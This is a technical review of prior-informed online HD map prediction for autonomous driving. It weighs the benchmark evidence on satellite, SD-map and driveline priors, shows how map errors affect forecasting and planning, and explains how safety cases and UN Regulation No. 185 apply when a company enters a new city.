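An old HD map is a much stronger prior because most of it is usually still correct. It is also hard to test, because the test needs streets that have changed since the map was made. *Trust, but Verify* (2022) points out that nuScenes and the first Argoverse dataset contain no real map changes, and provides more than 200 drives past real changes. Most researchers instead imitate an old map by altering the current one. For example, *Mind the map! Accounting for existing map information when estimating online HDMaps* (2023) either shifts each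 line at random by about a metre, or deletes half the dividers and crossings, adds a few false crossings and slightly warps the rest.

*PriorDrive* (Zeng, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses the first of these methods. Its model receives the true HD map with each element shifted at random, an SD map, and maps that a model predicted on other drives past the same place. On the original nuScenes split, it scored 75.8 mAP after 24 passes through the training data, compared with 61.5 for MapTRv2. Without the HD map it scored 69.3, without the earlier predictions 70.6, and without the SD map 72.9. Longer training raised the full model's score to 80.5.

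On the StreamMapNet split, PriorDrive scored only 42.5, which is surprisingly low for a model that receives a slightly shifted copy of the answer. Suppose a program simply copied the shifted map. For long, straight lines, only the sideways shift matters. With a standard deviation of 1 m, 38% of the lines would be within 0.5 m of their true position, 68% within 1 m and 87% within 1.5 m. If the program gave every line the same confidence, precision would equal the share of correct lines, p, until recall also reached p, so AP would be about p²:

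(0.38² + 0.68² + 0.87²) / 3 ≈ 0.45, or 45 mAP.

This figure is rough because real maps also have short and curved elements, but it suggests that on new streets PriorDrive did no better with its cameras and three priors than it could have done by copying one of the priors. Its much higher score on the original split probably depends on the training data containing the correct positions of the same lines.

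*M3TR* (Immel, Fehler and colleagues, 2024) argues that random shifts are unrealistic. A road change usually leaves most of the map correct and makes only a few related elements wrong, such as all the lines of a road that gains a cycle lane. *M3TR* therefore removes whole groups of elements from the true map, such as the car's own lane or everything except the road boundaries, and the model has to fill in what is missing.

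The M3TR evaluation also scores only the elements missing from the prior. If eight of a map's ten elements are in the prior, a model that only copies those eight would have an ordinary AP of about 80 but would score 0 on the missing elements. By this measure, M3TR beat an earlier method by up to 4.3 points. Training with many different gaps also improved its accuracy when it had no prior, by up to 1.4 points. But the method assumes that the outdated parts of the map have already been identified and removed, which may be the hardest part of the task.

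Bateman, Xu and colleagues at the self-driving company Nuro tested models trained on artificially damaged maps against real changes, using several years of the company's driving data (*Exploring Real World Map Change Generalization of Prior-Informed HD Map Prediction Models*, 2024). The models did substantially worse on real changes than on artificial ones, which limits how useful such models currently are. *ArgoTweak* (2025) tries to reduce this gap with realistic, hand-made old maps. Training on these worked significantly better than training on artificial damage. A team that wants to use old maps should therefore test on streets that have really changed, even if it can find only a few dozen.

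### Lane centre lines as a lighter prior

*D2HDMap* (Shon, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) uses only drivelines, the paths vehicles follow along each lane, as its map input. They don't include painted markings or kerbs, so the model still has to detect these in the images. Drivelines should also need less upkeep than a full HD map. The model builds on *Uni-PrevPredMap* (2025), which is trained both with and without a map so that it still works where no map exists.

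Shon and colleagues tested models trained with different priors on new streets, then removed the prior and tested them again:

| Prior used in training | nuScenes, with prior | nuScenes, prior removed | Argoverse 2, with prior | Argoverse 2, prior removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivelines | 44.8 | 37.8 | 65.7 | 55.5 |
| Full HD map | 80.7 | 38.4 | 96.2 | 58.4 |
| Both | 87.6 | 39.1 | 95.4 | 54.1 |

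On nuScenes, drivelines raised the score for dividers from 35.4 to 48.6 and for boundaries from 55.1 to 63.3, but did not improve the score for crossings, which run across the lanes. These results are safer to use than those for Argoverse 2, where the paper's text gives 57.0 instead of 65.7 for drivelines.

Without its prior, the driveline model loses only 7.0 points on nuScenes, while the HD-map model loses 42.3. The driveline model loses less mainly because its prior had improved its accuracy less. When neither model has a prior, the HD-map model is slightly more accurate on both datasets. Shon and colleagues interpret the smaller loss differently, as a sign that drivelines encourage the model to keep using its cameras.

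The drivelines in this experiment also came from the datasets' own HD maps, so their positions were nearly perfect. A developer without an HD map would have to get drivelines from another source, such as recorded vehicle paths, and would probably see a smaller gain.

### Satellite images and ReSMap

A satellite image shows road paint and kerbs, which an SD map doesn't. *ReSMap* combines satellite images taken in advance with images from the car's cameras, and is designed to keep working if the cameras fail. It crops the satellite images to the area around the car, and their pixels can be as small as 15 cm.

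The camera and satellite encoders each produce a top-down grid. For every cell, a small output layer on each grid estimates how likely it is that the cell contains a map element. ReSMap uses the highest of these class probabilities as a reliability score, r, and averages the features, F, accordingly:

F_fused = (r_camera × F_camera + r_satellite × F_satellite) / (r_camera + r_satellite)

If the reliability is 0.8 for the cameras and 0.4 for the satellite image, the cameras contribute two thirds of the result. If a lorry then blocks the cameras' view of the road and their reliability falls to 0.1, the cameras contribute only a fifth.

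The decoder makes three copies of each map query. One reads the camera grid, one the satellite grid and one the fused grid, and the network merges them using learned weights. An earlier version had separate queries for each source. The camera queries became best at detecting road boundaries, so the satellite queries were rarely trained on them. When the three front cameras failed, its boundary score fell from 51.0 to 22.1 because no other queries could replace the camera queries.

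The table compares ReSMap with other models on the StreamMapNet split of nuScenes:

| Model | Input besides cameras | 60 × 30 m | 100 × 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamMapNet | none | 34.1 | 22.4 |
| MapTracker | none | 40.3 | 36.2 |
| DAMap | lidar | 39.4 | 30.0 |
| SDTagNet | SD map | 25.8 | 22.7 |
| SatforHDMap | satellite image | 27.0 | 20.1 |
| AerialFusionMapNet | satellite image | 54.7 | 53.0 |
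| ReSMap, current frame only | satellite image | 47.3 | 49.9 |
| ReSMap, with memory | satellite image | 54.9 | 54.7 |

The larger area has looser distance thresholds, of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 m, so equal scores at the two ranges don't mean equal accuracy.

ReSMap with memory, which stores earlier frames the way MapTracker does, scores 14.6 points higher than MapTracker at close range and 18.5 points higher at long range. More than half of the close-range gain comes from pedestrian crossings, whose broad white stripes are easy to see from above. Their score rose from 45.9 to 69.5. The score for lane dividers, which matter more for keeping the car in its lane, rose only from 30.0 to 36.6.

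SatforHDMap's low score shows that adding a satellite image isn't enough by itself. *AerialFusionMapNet*, which is nearly as accurate as ReSMap, first trains its satellite encoder alone on rotated images, then freezes it and trains the camera features to resemble the satellite features. This two-stage method reached 54.7 mAP, compared with 49.7 for ordinary joint training with the same encoder.

The gain can vary considerably between datasets. On Argoverse 2, ReSMap used Google Maps images taken several years before or after the drives, without correcting their alignment. It scored 75.8 with memory, only 4.5 points more than MapTracker, and 67.4 without memory, which is lower than MapTracker's score.

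The gain was larger on the other dataset, which covers German streets. *A Unified Benchmark for Aerial-Enhanced Autonomous Driving* (Lengerer, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2026) used official aerial photographs with 20 cm pixels and tested the models on streets not used for training. StreamMapNet scored 30.9 at close range and 17.5 at long range, while AerialFusionMapNet scored 41.3 and 40.4. The score for dividers rose by 10.5 points at close range, a larger gain than on nuScenes.

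Lengerer and colleagues also tested a harder task with 53 classes, including traffic lights and signs. A model that used only aerial images scored higher than the camera-only model on lane markings (19.1 versus 14.9) but much lower on traffic lights (7.3 versus 18.2). Finer images with 8 cm pixels raised the combined model's score from 18.0 to 24.5 at close range. At long range, the model also detected more elements with the finer images, but its score for how lanes connect fell from 36.5 to 22.4, so sharper images don't guarantee a more usable map.

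Aerial images can also help when they are used only in training. StreamMapNet-CVS uses them to teach the camera network what the ground looks like from above. On new nuScenes streets, this added 4.3 points at close range and 9.9 at long range. On the German streets, it added 0.7 and 4.0. The method is worth trying even if the gain is small, because it requires nothing extra in the car and outdated images can't cause errors there.

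### Switching off the cameras

*ReSMap* tests how much the satellite image contributes on its own by replacing camera images with black ones at inference. With the front camera black, ReSMap with memory fell from 54.9 to 50.3 mAP on new nuScenes streets, and MapTracker fell from 40.3 to 23.0. With the three front cameras black, ReSMap with memory scored 45.1 and MapTracker 10.8.

The table gives the results with all six cameras on and with all six black, on both the original and the StreamMapNet split:

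| Model | Original split, on | Original split, black | New streets, on | New streets, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapTracker | 76.1 | 0.1 | 40.3 | 0.1 |
| SDTagNet | 62.0 | 14.5 | 25.8 | 4.0 |
| SatforHDMap | 55.2 | 31.8 | 27.0 | 14.3 |
| ReSMap, current frame only | 82.8 | 78.7 | 47.3 | 40.1 |
| ReSMap, with memory | 84.9 | 62.5 | 54.9 | 32.9 |

On new streets, ReSMap without memory is as accurate with no camera images as MapTracker is with images from all six cameras. The version with memory is more accurate in normal use but less accurate when the cameras black out, because it stores features from the black images and keeps combining them with new ones. A developer who wants satellite images as a backup could clear the memory when a camera fails, or run the version without memory alongside.

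This ability seems to come from the design rather than from training on simulated failures. ReSMap's training sometimes blanks out or distorts camera features, but leaving this step out of an earlier version's training only lowered its blackout score from 36.0 to 35.5.

The test assumes a perfectly placed satellite image, and a car with no working cameras also can't detect traffic unless it has other sensors. The results are therefore more relevant to a single dirty or broken camera than to losing all of them. On Argoverse 2, where the satellite images are less carefully matched, the blackout reduced performance more. ReSMap without memory fell from 67.4 to 46.9.

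### How a prior can reveal the place

The same table shows how a prior can make memorisation worse. With all camera images blacked out, ReSMap without memory still scores 78.7 on the original split, but only 40.1 on new streets. The satellite image alone is enough for the model to reproduce the map of a familiar place. An SD map has the same effect on a smaller scale. It doesn't contain exact lane positions, yet SDTagNet scores 14.5 from the SD map alone on the original split and 4.0 on new streets.

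Few places share the same pattern of bends, junctions and buildings, so a network can learn to recognise a place from its prior and reproduce the HD map that goes with it. It can also do this from the car's camera images, but those change with traffic, weather and time of day, while the SD map and satellite image are the same on every visit. *AerialFusionMapNet* points out that when training and test areas overlap, the model receives the same overhead picture in both. On the original nuScenes split, it scored 87.2 in areas covered by the training data. At long range, it scored 90.1 in those areas and 39.3 outside them, although the 39.3 is based on only 202 samples.

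Immel and colleagues found the same problem when they tested SDTagNet on the original Argoverse 2 split. At long range, the SD map added 13.6 points on this split and 5.9 on the near split. They conclude that SD maps worsen localisation overfitting when training and test streets overlap, because the maps leak additional information to the network.

In percentage terms, however, the two gains are almost equal. The score rose by 47% on the original split (from 28.9 to 42.5) and by 45% on the near split (from 13.0 to 18.9). SDTagNet therefore keeps 44% of its accuracy on new streets, about the same as MapTRv2, which keeps 45%. The blackout results are stronger evidence of memorisation because they remove the camera's contribution. Either way, anyone who judged SDTagNet by the original split would expect more than twice the long-range gain, in points, that it delivers on new streets.

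Hiding street names doesn't solve the problem, since SDTagNet's language model already learns to ignore names and catalogue numbers. Immel and colleagues also tried randomly shifting the SD map during training, leaving out some of its elements and hiding some of its tags. Each of these lowered accuracy on new streets from 48.1 to between 43.8 and 47.4.

A team can run the blackout test on its own model, using streets from the training data and streets from elsewhere. If the model draws exact lanes from an SD map alone on the training streets but not elsewhere, it has memorised the training streets.

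### Misplaced and outdated priors

The car uses its estimated position to find the right part of a prior, so an error in that position shifts the whole prior. An error in heading shifts distant points more than near ones. If the heading is off by 2.5°, a point 30 m ahead moves 1.3 m to the side.

*AerialFusionMapNet* tested the effect of misalignment by shifting every satellite image in a random direction. Accuracy was stable for shifts up to 0.2 m, then declined gradually, and was still competitive at about 0.6 m. The images already had an average alignment error of about 0.16 m, so the total error was sometimes larger than the shift. Looking up a pre-built HD map involves errors of a similar size, so a car that can use one should also be able to use a satellite image. Phone-grade positioning is unlikely to be accurate enough.

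ReSMap's test used larger errors but applied them to only a fifth of the samples. It shifted each affected image by about a metre, rotated it by about 5°, or did both. The mAP fell from 54.9 to 51.9. If the affected fifth caused the whole loss of 3 points, those samples lost about 15 points each. With the same errors on every sample, ReSMap would then score about 40, the same as MapTracker without any satellite image. This is a rough estimate because mAP isn't a simple average over samples.

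D2HDMap lost its advantage at about the same level of error. It scored 44.8 with exact positions, 38.8 with position errors of about 0.5 m and 36.0 with errors of about 1 m, compared with 37.8 without drivelines. The errors also affected its memory of earlier predictions, so the drivelines may not account for the whole loss. These figures come from models trained with position errors. With errors of about 1 m and 5°, this training raised the score from 27.8 to 33.9, so any team using a prior should include such errors in training.

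An outdated image is harder to guard against. Suppose a city turns one of three lanes into a cycle lane, and the satellite image still shows the old paint. ReSMap's reliability score measures how clearly a grid shows a map element, not whether the element still exists. Sharp old paint could therefore outweigh worn new paint. *ReSMap* lists repainting and construction as limitations but doesn't measure their effect. Lengerer and colleagues chose images taken as close as possible to the drives, but couldn't isolate the effect of the remaining time gap either.

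Tunnels, dense trees and tall buildings can hide the road in satellite images. The public datasets don't pair such scenes with good satellite images, so the published scores don't measure how ReSMap would handle them. A developer can list these places from a map before driving there and test them separately. The model also needs to work when the prior is missing, which is why Uni-PrevPredMap includes that case in training.

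### Choosing a prior for a new city

None of the main tests of SDTagNet, PriorDrive, D2HDMap, AerialFusionMapNet or ReSMap holds out whole cities. The closest test is the Boston-to-Singapore one, in which GenMapping, with its OpenStreetMap prior, scored slightly higher than LSS without one. The two models also differ in other ways, so the map may not be the reason for the higher score.

In a new city, the prior may differ as well as the streets. Volunteer mappers may tag roads differently, and aerial images may have different colours, shadows or pixel sizes. A useful experiment would be to train the same model with and without a prior on the Argoverse 2 city folds. Until someone does this, a team should measure how much the prior helps on a small labelled area in the new city, testing with the prior correct, shifted, outdated and missing.

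It should also compare the result with the best camera-only model. MapLightning scores 45.8 on the StreamMapNet split of nuScenes without any prior, higher than PriorDrive with three priors or D2HDMap with drivelines. ReSMap scores 9 points higher than MapLightning on that split, but less than 2 points higher on Argoverse 2.

The table gives gains in mAP on new streets in familiar cities. The driveline result compares a model with and without its prior. The other rows compare different models, or versions of a model, so some of the gain may not come from the prior.

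| Prior | Gain at close range | Gain at long range | What must be true | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD map (SDTagNet) | 0.4 to 1.6 | 4.1 to 5.9 | OpenStreetMap is about as detailed as in the training cities | missing tags, roads that don't match, wrong direction on one-way streets |
| Drivelines (D2HDMap) | 7.0 on nuScenes | not reported | accurate lane paths exist and position error is below about 0.5 m | misplaced lanes, no help with crossings |
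| Shifted HD map with two other priors (PriorDrive) | about 13 on nuScenes | not reported | most of the old map is still correct | the model copies elements that have changed |
| Satellite image in the car (ReSMap, AerialFusionMapNet) | 4.5 to 20.6 | 18.5 to 30.6 | the image is recent and clear, and position error is below about 0.5 m | repainted roads, tunnels, trees, shadows, wrong position |
| Satellite image in training only (StreamMapNet-CVS) | 0.7 to 4.3 | 4.0 to 9.9 | well-aligned images of the training cities exist | little or no gain, and no backup if a camera fails |

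## What a wrong map does to the car's driving

A lower mAP shows that a map has got worse, but not how dangerous its errors are. Suppose a test area has 100 true dividers. A model that draws 99 of them perfectly and misses one on an empty one-way street loses one point of divider AP. A model that draws all 100 but also invents one, creating a false lane into oncoming traffic, loses at most one point, and loses nothing if the invented line has the lowest confidence of all. This is because the usual calculation takes, for each level of recall, the best precision reached at that level or above.

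The score also does not account for where an error is or how long it lasts. A line behind the car counts as much as one ahead, so *Impact of Localization Errors on Label Quality for Online HD Map Construction* (2026) scores the map separately at different distances. *Stability Under Scrutiny* (2025) adds that ordinary evaluation does not measure stability. A divider that flickers on and off could make a car change its plan repeatedly.

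Bencheikh Lehocine, Lilja and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Chamfer Distance*, replace the pass-or-fail thresholds with a graded error. Their method pairs the points of two lines in order and adds up the distances, D, with a charge of 0.75 m for each unpaired point. It then scales the result from 0 to 1:

error = 2D / (0.75 × number of points in both lines + D)

For a 20-point divider drawn 0.8 m to the side, D is 16 m and the error is 32/46, or 0.70. Under mAP, the same line counts as fully correct at two of the three thresholds. The new score doesn't measure danger either, because a missing line adds half a point to the total error wherever it is, and so does an invented line predicted with full confidence.

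### From the map to the steering

In a conventional self-driving system, the map affects the car's behaviour in several steps:

1. A forecasting model combines the map with the recent movement of other road users and proposes several future paths for each of them.
2. The software chooses the lanes that lead towards the destination.
3. The planner generates candidate paths for the car, usually close to the centre of those lanes.
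4. It scores each candidate for collisions, leaving the road, driving the wrong way and comfort, and picks the best.

*MP3* (Casas, Sadat and Urtasun, 2021) points out that without the lanes, the planner in step 3 has to search all the paths that the car could physically follow.

The same map error can be harmless on one road and serious on another. Suppose the model misses the divider between two 3.5 m lanes, and the planner treats them as one 7 m lane. A 1.9 m wide car that centres itself in that lane drives along the true divider. This does no harm on an empty one-way street, but on a two-way street it puts half of the car's width, 0.95 m, in the path of oncoming traffic.

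### Measuring forecasts of other road users

Most studies of the effect of map errors stop at step 1 and use three standard measures. Gu and colleagues calculate these from six proposed three-second paths per road user. The path that ends closest to the road user's true position counts as the best.

- Minimum average displacement error (minADE) is the average distance between the best path and the true path over the three seconds.
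- Minimum final displacement error (minFDE) is the distance between their endpoints.
- The miss rate is the share of cases in which that final distance exceeds 2 m.

If the best predicted path for a turning van is off by 0.9 m on average and ends 2.3 m from the van's true position, the van contributes 0.9 m to the minADE average and 2.3 m to the minFDE average, and it counts as one miss. The other five paths don't affect the score, even if they all run into a wall.

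Gu and colleagues combined several mapping models with two forecasting models, HiVT and DenseTNT, on the original nuScenes split. Zheng and colleagues later ran a similar test on the near split, using only HiVT. In both tests, a separate copy of HiVT learned to use each mapping model's output. The table shows the HiVT results for mapping models with an uncertainty head:

| Mapping model | Original: mAP | Original: minADE | Original: miss rate | Near: mAP | Near: minADE | Near: miss rate |
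|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapTR | 45.3 | 0.385 m | 8.3% | 12.2 | 0.432 m | 12.9% |
| MapTRv2 | 55.9 | 0.393 m | 8.6% | 18.0 | 0.435 m | 12.7% |
| MapTRv2 with lane centre lines | 46.6 | 0.373 m | 7.3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| StreamMapNet | 70.4 | 0.385 m | 8.6% | 10.9 | 0.440 m | 14.1% |
| MapLightning, no exchange between image tokens | not tested | not tested | not tested | 23.4 | 0.438 m | 13.9% |
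| MapLightning | not tested | not tested | not tested | 32.4 | 0.406 m | 11.7% |

A more accurate map didn't reliably give better forecasts. On the original split, MapTRv2's maps scored 10.6 points higher than MapTR's, but the forecasts made from them were slightly worse. The kind of map mattered more. The MapTRv2 version that also draws lane centre lines gave the best forecasts, although its mAP was lower than the ordinary version's.

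On the near split, the five models' map accuracy ranged from 10.9 to 32.4 mAP, but their minADE differed by only 3.4 cm (0.440 to 0.406 m). The miss rate ranged from 14.1% to 11.7%, and minFDE from 0.981 to 0.914 m. Even this weak relationship between map accuracy and prediction error depends on the full MapLightning model. Among the other four models, MapTR had the second-lowest mAP but the best minADE.

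### Why the forecasts changed so little

HiVT may rely mainly on past movement. Most vehicles keep roughly the same speed and direction for three seconds, so their recent movement is enough for a fair forecast. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AMap*, tested this by deleting parts of MapTR's maps before HiVT used them. Deleting everything ahead of the car raised minADE by only 9.7%, from 0.386 to 0.423 m, and the miss rate from 8.5% to 10.3%. Deleting everything behind the car made almost no difference. They also found that using memory of earlier frames improves the map mainly behind the car, so some of the mAP these models gain is of little use for forecasting.

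DenseTNT depends more on the map than HiVT does because it chooses possible endpoints from the lanes. In Gu and colleagues' tests without the uncertainty head, its miss rate was 15.2% with predicted lane centre lines, 25.7% with StreamMapNet's maps, 35.4% with MapTR's and 41.4% with MapTRv2's. The small effect on the near split may therefore be specific to HiVT. Better forecasts don't prove that a map is correct, however, since DenseTNT's miss rate was higher with the true centre lines (19.0%) than with the predicted ones. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the mapping model sometimes drawing several centre lines in one lane, which gave DenseTNT more endpoints to choose from.

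The average may also hide rare but serious errors. A 3.4 cm rise in minADE could mean that every forecast is 3.4 cm worse, or that one in a hundred is 3.4 m worse and the rest are unchanged. Gu and colleagues show a serious error at a bus terminal, where StreamMapNet drew road boundaries through the middle of the road and DenseTNT forecast that a vehicle would move towards pedestrians. The miss rate is more sensitive to such errors than minADE. For the three models tested on both splits, minADE was 11% to 14% higher on the near split, while the miss rate was 49% to 64% higher. Map errors may not explain the whole increase, because HiVT also had to forecast traffic on unfamiliar streets.

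HiVT's training may add to the problem. HiVT was presumably trained on maps that the mapping model produced of its own training streets. Those maps are much more accurate than maps of new streets, so it may rely too heavily on a bad map. A team could avoid this by dividing its training streets into five groups and mapping each group with a model trained on the other four, so that the forecasting model learns from maps with realistic errors.

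The map may also matter more for planning than for forecasting. Another driver's recent movement already reflects the real lanes, because that driver can see them. The automated car has to choose its own lane, and its recent movement doesn't show which lane to take at the next junction.

### Letting the planner drive on a predicted map

Testing how a wrong map affects the car's driving requires a closed-loop simulation, in which the planner's decisions move the car and so affect what it encounters next. In an open-loop test, the planner makes a plan for each recorded moment, but the car never follows it.

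Casas and colleagues ran such a simulation with MP3, a system that uses lidar and predicts the map as grid cells. They tested it in 164 difficult 18-second scenarios, then repeated the test with the true map and route in place of the predicted ones. They adjusted the planner's cost weights for the true map, but the system still had to detect other road users from sensor data.

| Result | True map and route | Predicted map and route |
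|---|---|---|
| Scenarios completed without a fault | 84.8% | 74.4% |
| Scenarios in which the car left its route | 0% | 14.6% |
| Distance driven per collision | 685 m | 1,037 m |
| Distance driven per exit from the road | 1,822 m | 1,136 m |
| Distance driven per entry into oncoming traffic | 3,690 m | 1,465 m |

With the predicted map and route, the car entered oncoming traffic about 2.5 times as often per kilometre. But it collided less often, which Casas and colleagues attribute to the car sometimes leaving its route to avoid other vehicles. A team that counted only collisions would conclude the predicted map was safer.

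The experiment changes the map and the route together, so it doesn't show the effect of the map alone. In a separate test, removing the predicted route hardly changed how often the car entered oncoming traffic (once every 1,402 m, compared with 1,465 m), so the map probably accounts for more of the first experiment's difference in oncoming-traffic entries than the route does. The result may not apply to camera-based models that draw lines. MP3 keeps a probability for each grid cell and favours slower driving where the lanes are uncertain, which a planner that receives only finished lines can't do.

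Common planning benchmarks can't fill this gap. nuPlan, a widely used closed-loop simulator, gives planners the true map, as *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) notes. A planner can therefore score well there without having to cope with a misplaced divider.

### Driving models in unfamiliar places

End-to-end driving models learn to plan directly from sensor data. When Poh and colleagues retrained one such model, SparseDrive, on the near split of nuScenes, its collision rate in open-loop tests rose from 0.08% to 0.79%, and the average distance between its plan and the human driver's path rose from 0.61 to 0.76 m. Its map became much worse, but so did its detection of other road users, and the test streets were different. Any of these could have caused the extra collisions.

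A change of city had a larger effect on the planned path. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that SparseDrive, trained only on Boston, had an average planning error of 0.61 m in Boston and between 1.06 and 1.32 m in three Singapore districts. The collision rate rose from 0.01% to between 0.10% and 0.51%. The driving side, road markings and traffic all changed along with the streets, so the test can't show how much the map contributed to these increases.

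In NAVSIM tests that compared models on the same scenes, Poh and colleagues found that training DiffusionDrive on the geographic split instead of the original one lowered its average driving score by 6.0 points. Most of the drop came from complete failures, as the share of scenes scoring zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6%. The average of the remaining scenes fell by only 1.4 points. Plans that left the road by at least half a metre accounted for 2.7 of the 6.0 points.

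A bad map isn't necessarily the cause of these failures. DrivoR, which doesn't predict a map, lost 3.4 points in the same test. A model that does predict a map doesn't always use it when planning. In one left turn, DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser both steered off the road even though their predicted maps showed that the planned position was outside it.

Planning can also go wrong in a new city for reasons unrelated to map perception. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) transferred driving policies from Singapore to Boston and Pittsburgh, where policies adapted to the new city did substantially better than unadapted ones. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) trained three policies in one town in the CARLA simulator and found average success rates of only 6% to 14% in closed-loop tests in four other towns. Neither paper measured the effect of errors in a predicted map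 separately.

None of these experiments measures how much of the danger in a new city comes from the map. A team can measure this for its own system by running its planner on the new streets twice, once with the true map and once with the predicted one, with the same route and detected road users. Repeating both runs on familiar streets would show how much of the difference is due to the new location.

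### A golf cart on a university campus

In *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) installed an online mapping system on a six-seat golf cart at the University of California, San Diego. The system used two front cameras, a lidar and two RTX 3070 graphics cards. They chose SemVecNet because its design depends less on a particular set of cameras.

After training on nuScenes, the model scored 48.8 mAP on nuScenes but only 13.0 on the campus. Zhang and colleagues then labelled about 3.3 km of campus road and added it to the training data, which raised the campus score to 56.9. The score rose from 5.0 to 41.4 on roundabouts and from 12.1 to 60.1 on straight roads.

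The score of 56.9 doesn't show how well the model would work on new streets. Zhang and colleagues divided the recordings at random, so training and test frames came from the same four areas. The 2,114 frames came from 3.3 km of road, so many test frames were probably taken within a few metres of a training frame.

Zhang and colleagues also mapped an area outside the training and test data, but reported only examples. The system drew lane dividers, crossings and even bicycle lanes. At a junction under construction, it correctly showed a road narrowed by temporary white barriers, which were missing from an older satellite image. On the other side of the junction, orange traffic posts hid part of the road, and the system predicted the road's shape poorly. Hidden road and noisy input also distorted the map at another junction. The researchers recommend combining several frames before updating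 a map.

A person drove the cart while it collected the data, and the paper reports no test in which the cart steered by its predicted map. The deployment therefore shows that such a system can run on a real vehicle and learn a small area from local labels, but not that the resulting map is safe to drive on.

### Tracing a road incident to the map

None of the studies above traces an incident on a public road to a wrong predicted map. A video of a production car entering the wrong lane in a new city wouldn't be enough to show that its map was wrong, because the car might have mapped the lanes correctly and then followed a bad route, misunderstood a local rule or steered around another vehicle.

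A manufacturer can investigate whether a wrong map contributed to an incident if the car records its predicted map, its route, the detected road users and its chosen path. Engineers can then correct only the map and rerun the planner from just before the error. If the planner now stays in the correct lane, the wrong map contributed. If it makes the same mistake, correcting the map wouldn't have been enough to prevent it.

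## Making the safety case for a new city

The published tests don't show how often a wrong predicted map causes an incident, so a company entering a new city has to argue from its own evidence that the car will be safe enough there. Companies usually do this with a safety case, which the autonomous-product standard UL 4600 defines as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Because the definition includes the environment, a company can't apply an argument that holds for Boston to Singapore without checking each step again.

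The evidence in a safety case usually supports the conclusion without proving it, so a team should state next to each claim what finding would make them withdraw it.

### Describing where the car may drive

A safety case starts from the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which a driving feature is designed to operate. An ODD might be public roads in daylight, without snow, at up to 50 km/h, inside a boundary drawn on a map. A company then enters a new district by moving the boundary.

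Such a description doesn't separate the streets a mapping model can handle from those it can't. On the near split of nuScenes, MapTRv2 loses almost two thirds of its accuracy even though the cities, cameras and mix of weather stay the same. Under any ordinary ODD, the training and test streets would count as the same kind of place.

A company can narrow this gap by adding the features that affect mapping: driving side, road paint colours and their meanings, kerb types, typical lane widths, the share of roads without markings, and junction types. It can then compare how often each occurs in the training data and in the new city. If 8% of the new city's junctions are roundabouts but the training data contain only three roundabouts, the company can collect more examples or exclude roundabouts from the ODD. Comparing features cannot reveal whether a model has memorised its training streets, so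 the company also has to test it on streets in the new city.

UN negotiators have discussed when a new area requires a new safety argument. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules, summarises a proposal under which a company may not need to change the ODD if the new area falls within its existing limits and the company has considered the conditions there. Different traffic laws or traffic behaviour would require an amendment to the safety case. Another proposal on the site adds traffic density and new types of moving road users to these differences. A new district could match the old one in all these respects and still have streets that the model maps badly, so considering the conditions there should include testing the map.

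### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262, the older safety standard for vehicle electronics, deals with faults such as a failed chip. A network trained on Boston data can have no such fault, work as its engineers built it, and still draw one of Singapore's yellow parking lines as a lane divider, because its training didn't cover what the line means.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards of this kind, which it calls functional insufficiencies. Engineers who follow it look for triggering conditions, meaning circumstances that lead the system to behave dangerously. They classify scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or not. They then try to shrink both hazardous groups by improving the system or restricting its use, until the remaining risk meets a criterion they set in advance.

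Low sun and worn paint are easy to list as triggering conditions. A street that differs from those in the training data is harder to list, because an inspector can't identify it by looking at the street alone. The distance to the nearest training street and the difference in road shape, which Hubbertz and colleagues use to diagnose overfitting, would at least quantify how much it differs.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies the same thinking to machine learning. It treats a dataset as part of the product that engineers must specify, check and maintain, so a gap in the training data becomes a safety defect that they must find and resolve. UL 4600 lets the developer choose the tests but lists topics the safety case must address, including whether the training and test data cover the ODD. None of the three sets a minimum map accuracy.

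Teams can base the structure of their argument on published work. The University of York has published a set of reusable argument patterns for autonomous systems in complex environments. MISRA, a British-based group that writes guidelines for vehicle software, published one for ISO 26262 in 2019 and another for the hazards covered by ISO 21448 in 2020 (*Safety assurance argument context for automated driving*, MISRA, 2024). BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems design verification and validation* gives guidance for cars that drive themselves only in some conditions, from design through to monitoring after release.

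### The law as of December 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum voted for two sets of rules for automated driving systems. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is part of a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States. UN Regulation No. 185 is part of a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals.

Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of it on 30 July, which gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will take effect at the end of January 2027. Guidance on interpreting it is due for adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

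The rules require a car to drive at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*). Manufacturers also need an audited safety management system that covers the product's whole life (UN News, 2026). Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) show that the regulators chose to rely more on the safety case, the management system and in-service monitoring than on fixed pass/fail tests.

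The manufacturer therefore has to propose its own measures and defend them. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes a paragraph that requires the safety case to state the "methodology, metrics, and targets" used to judge whether testing covers the ODD. Another paragraph refers to foreseeable conditions "in the intended area of operation". A company that tested only in Munich would struggle to satisfy that paragraph for Naples. Under the quoted paragraphs, a mileage total alone is insufficient. Foretellix, which sells software for measuring test coverage, makes the stronger claim that miles driven don't count as evidence, which the quoted paragraphs don't support.

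Assessors may reach different verdicts at first. A British paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs lists requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no assessment instructions, and assessment instructions that match no requirement.

The European Union approves driverless vehicles under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), but only in small series of up to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares to lift that limit, starting with automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h. The limit still applies to driverless taxis on city streets.

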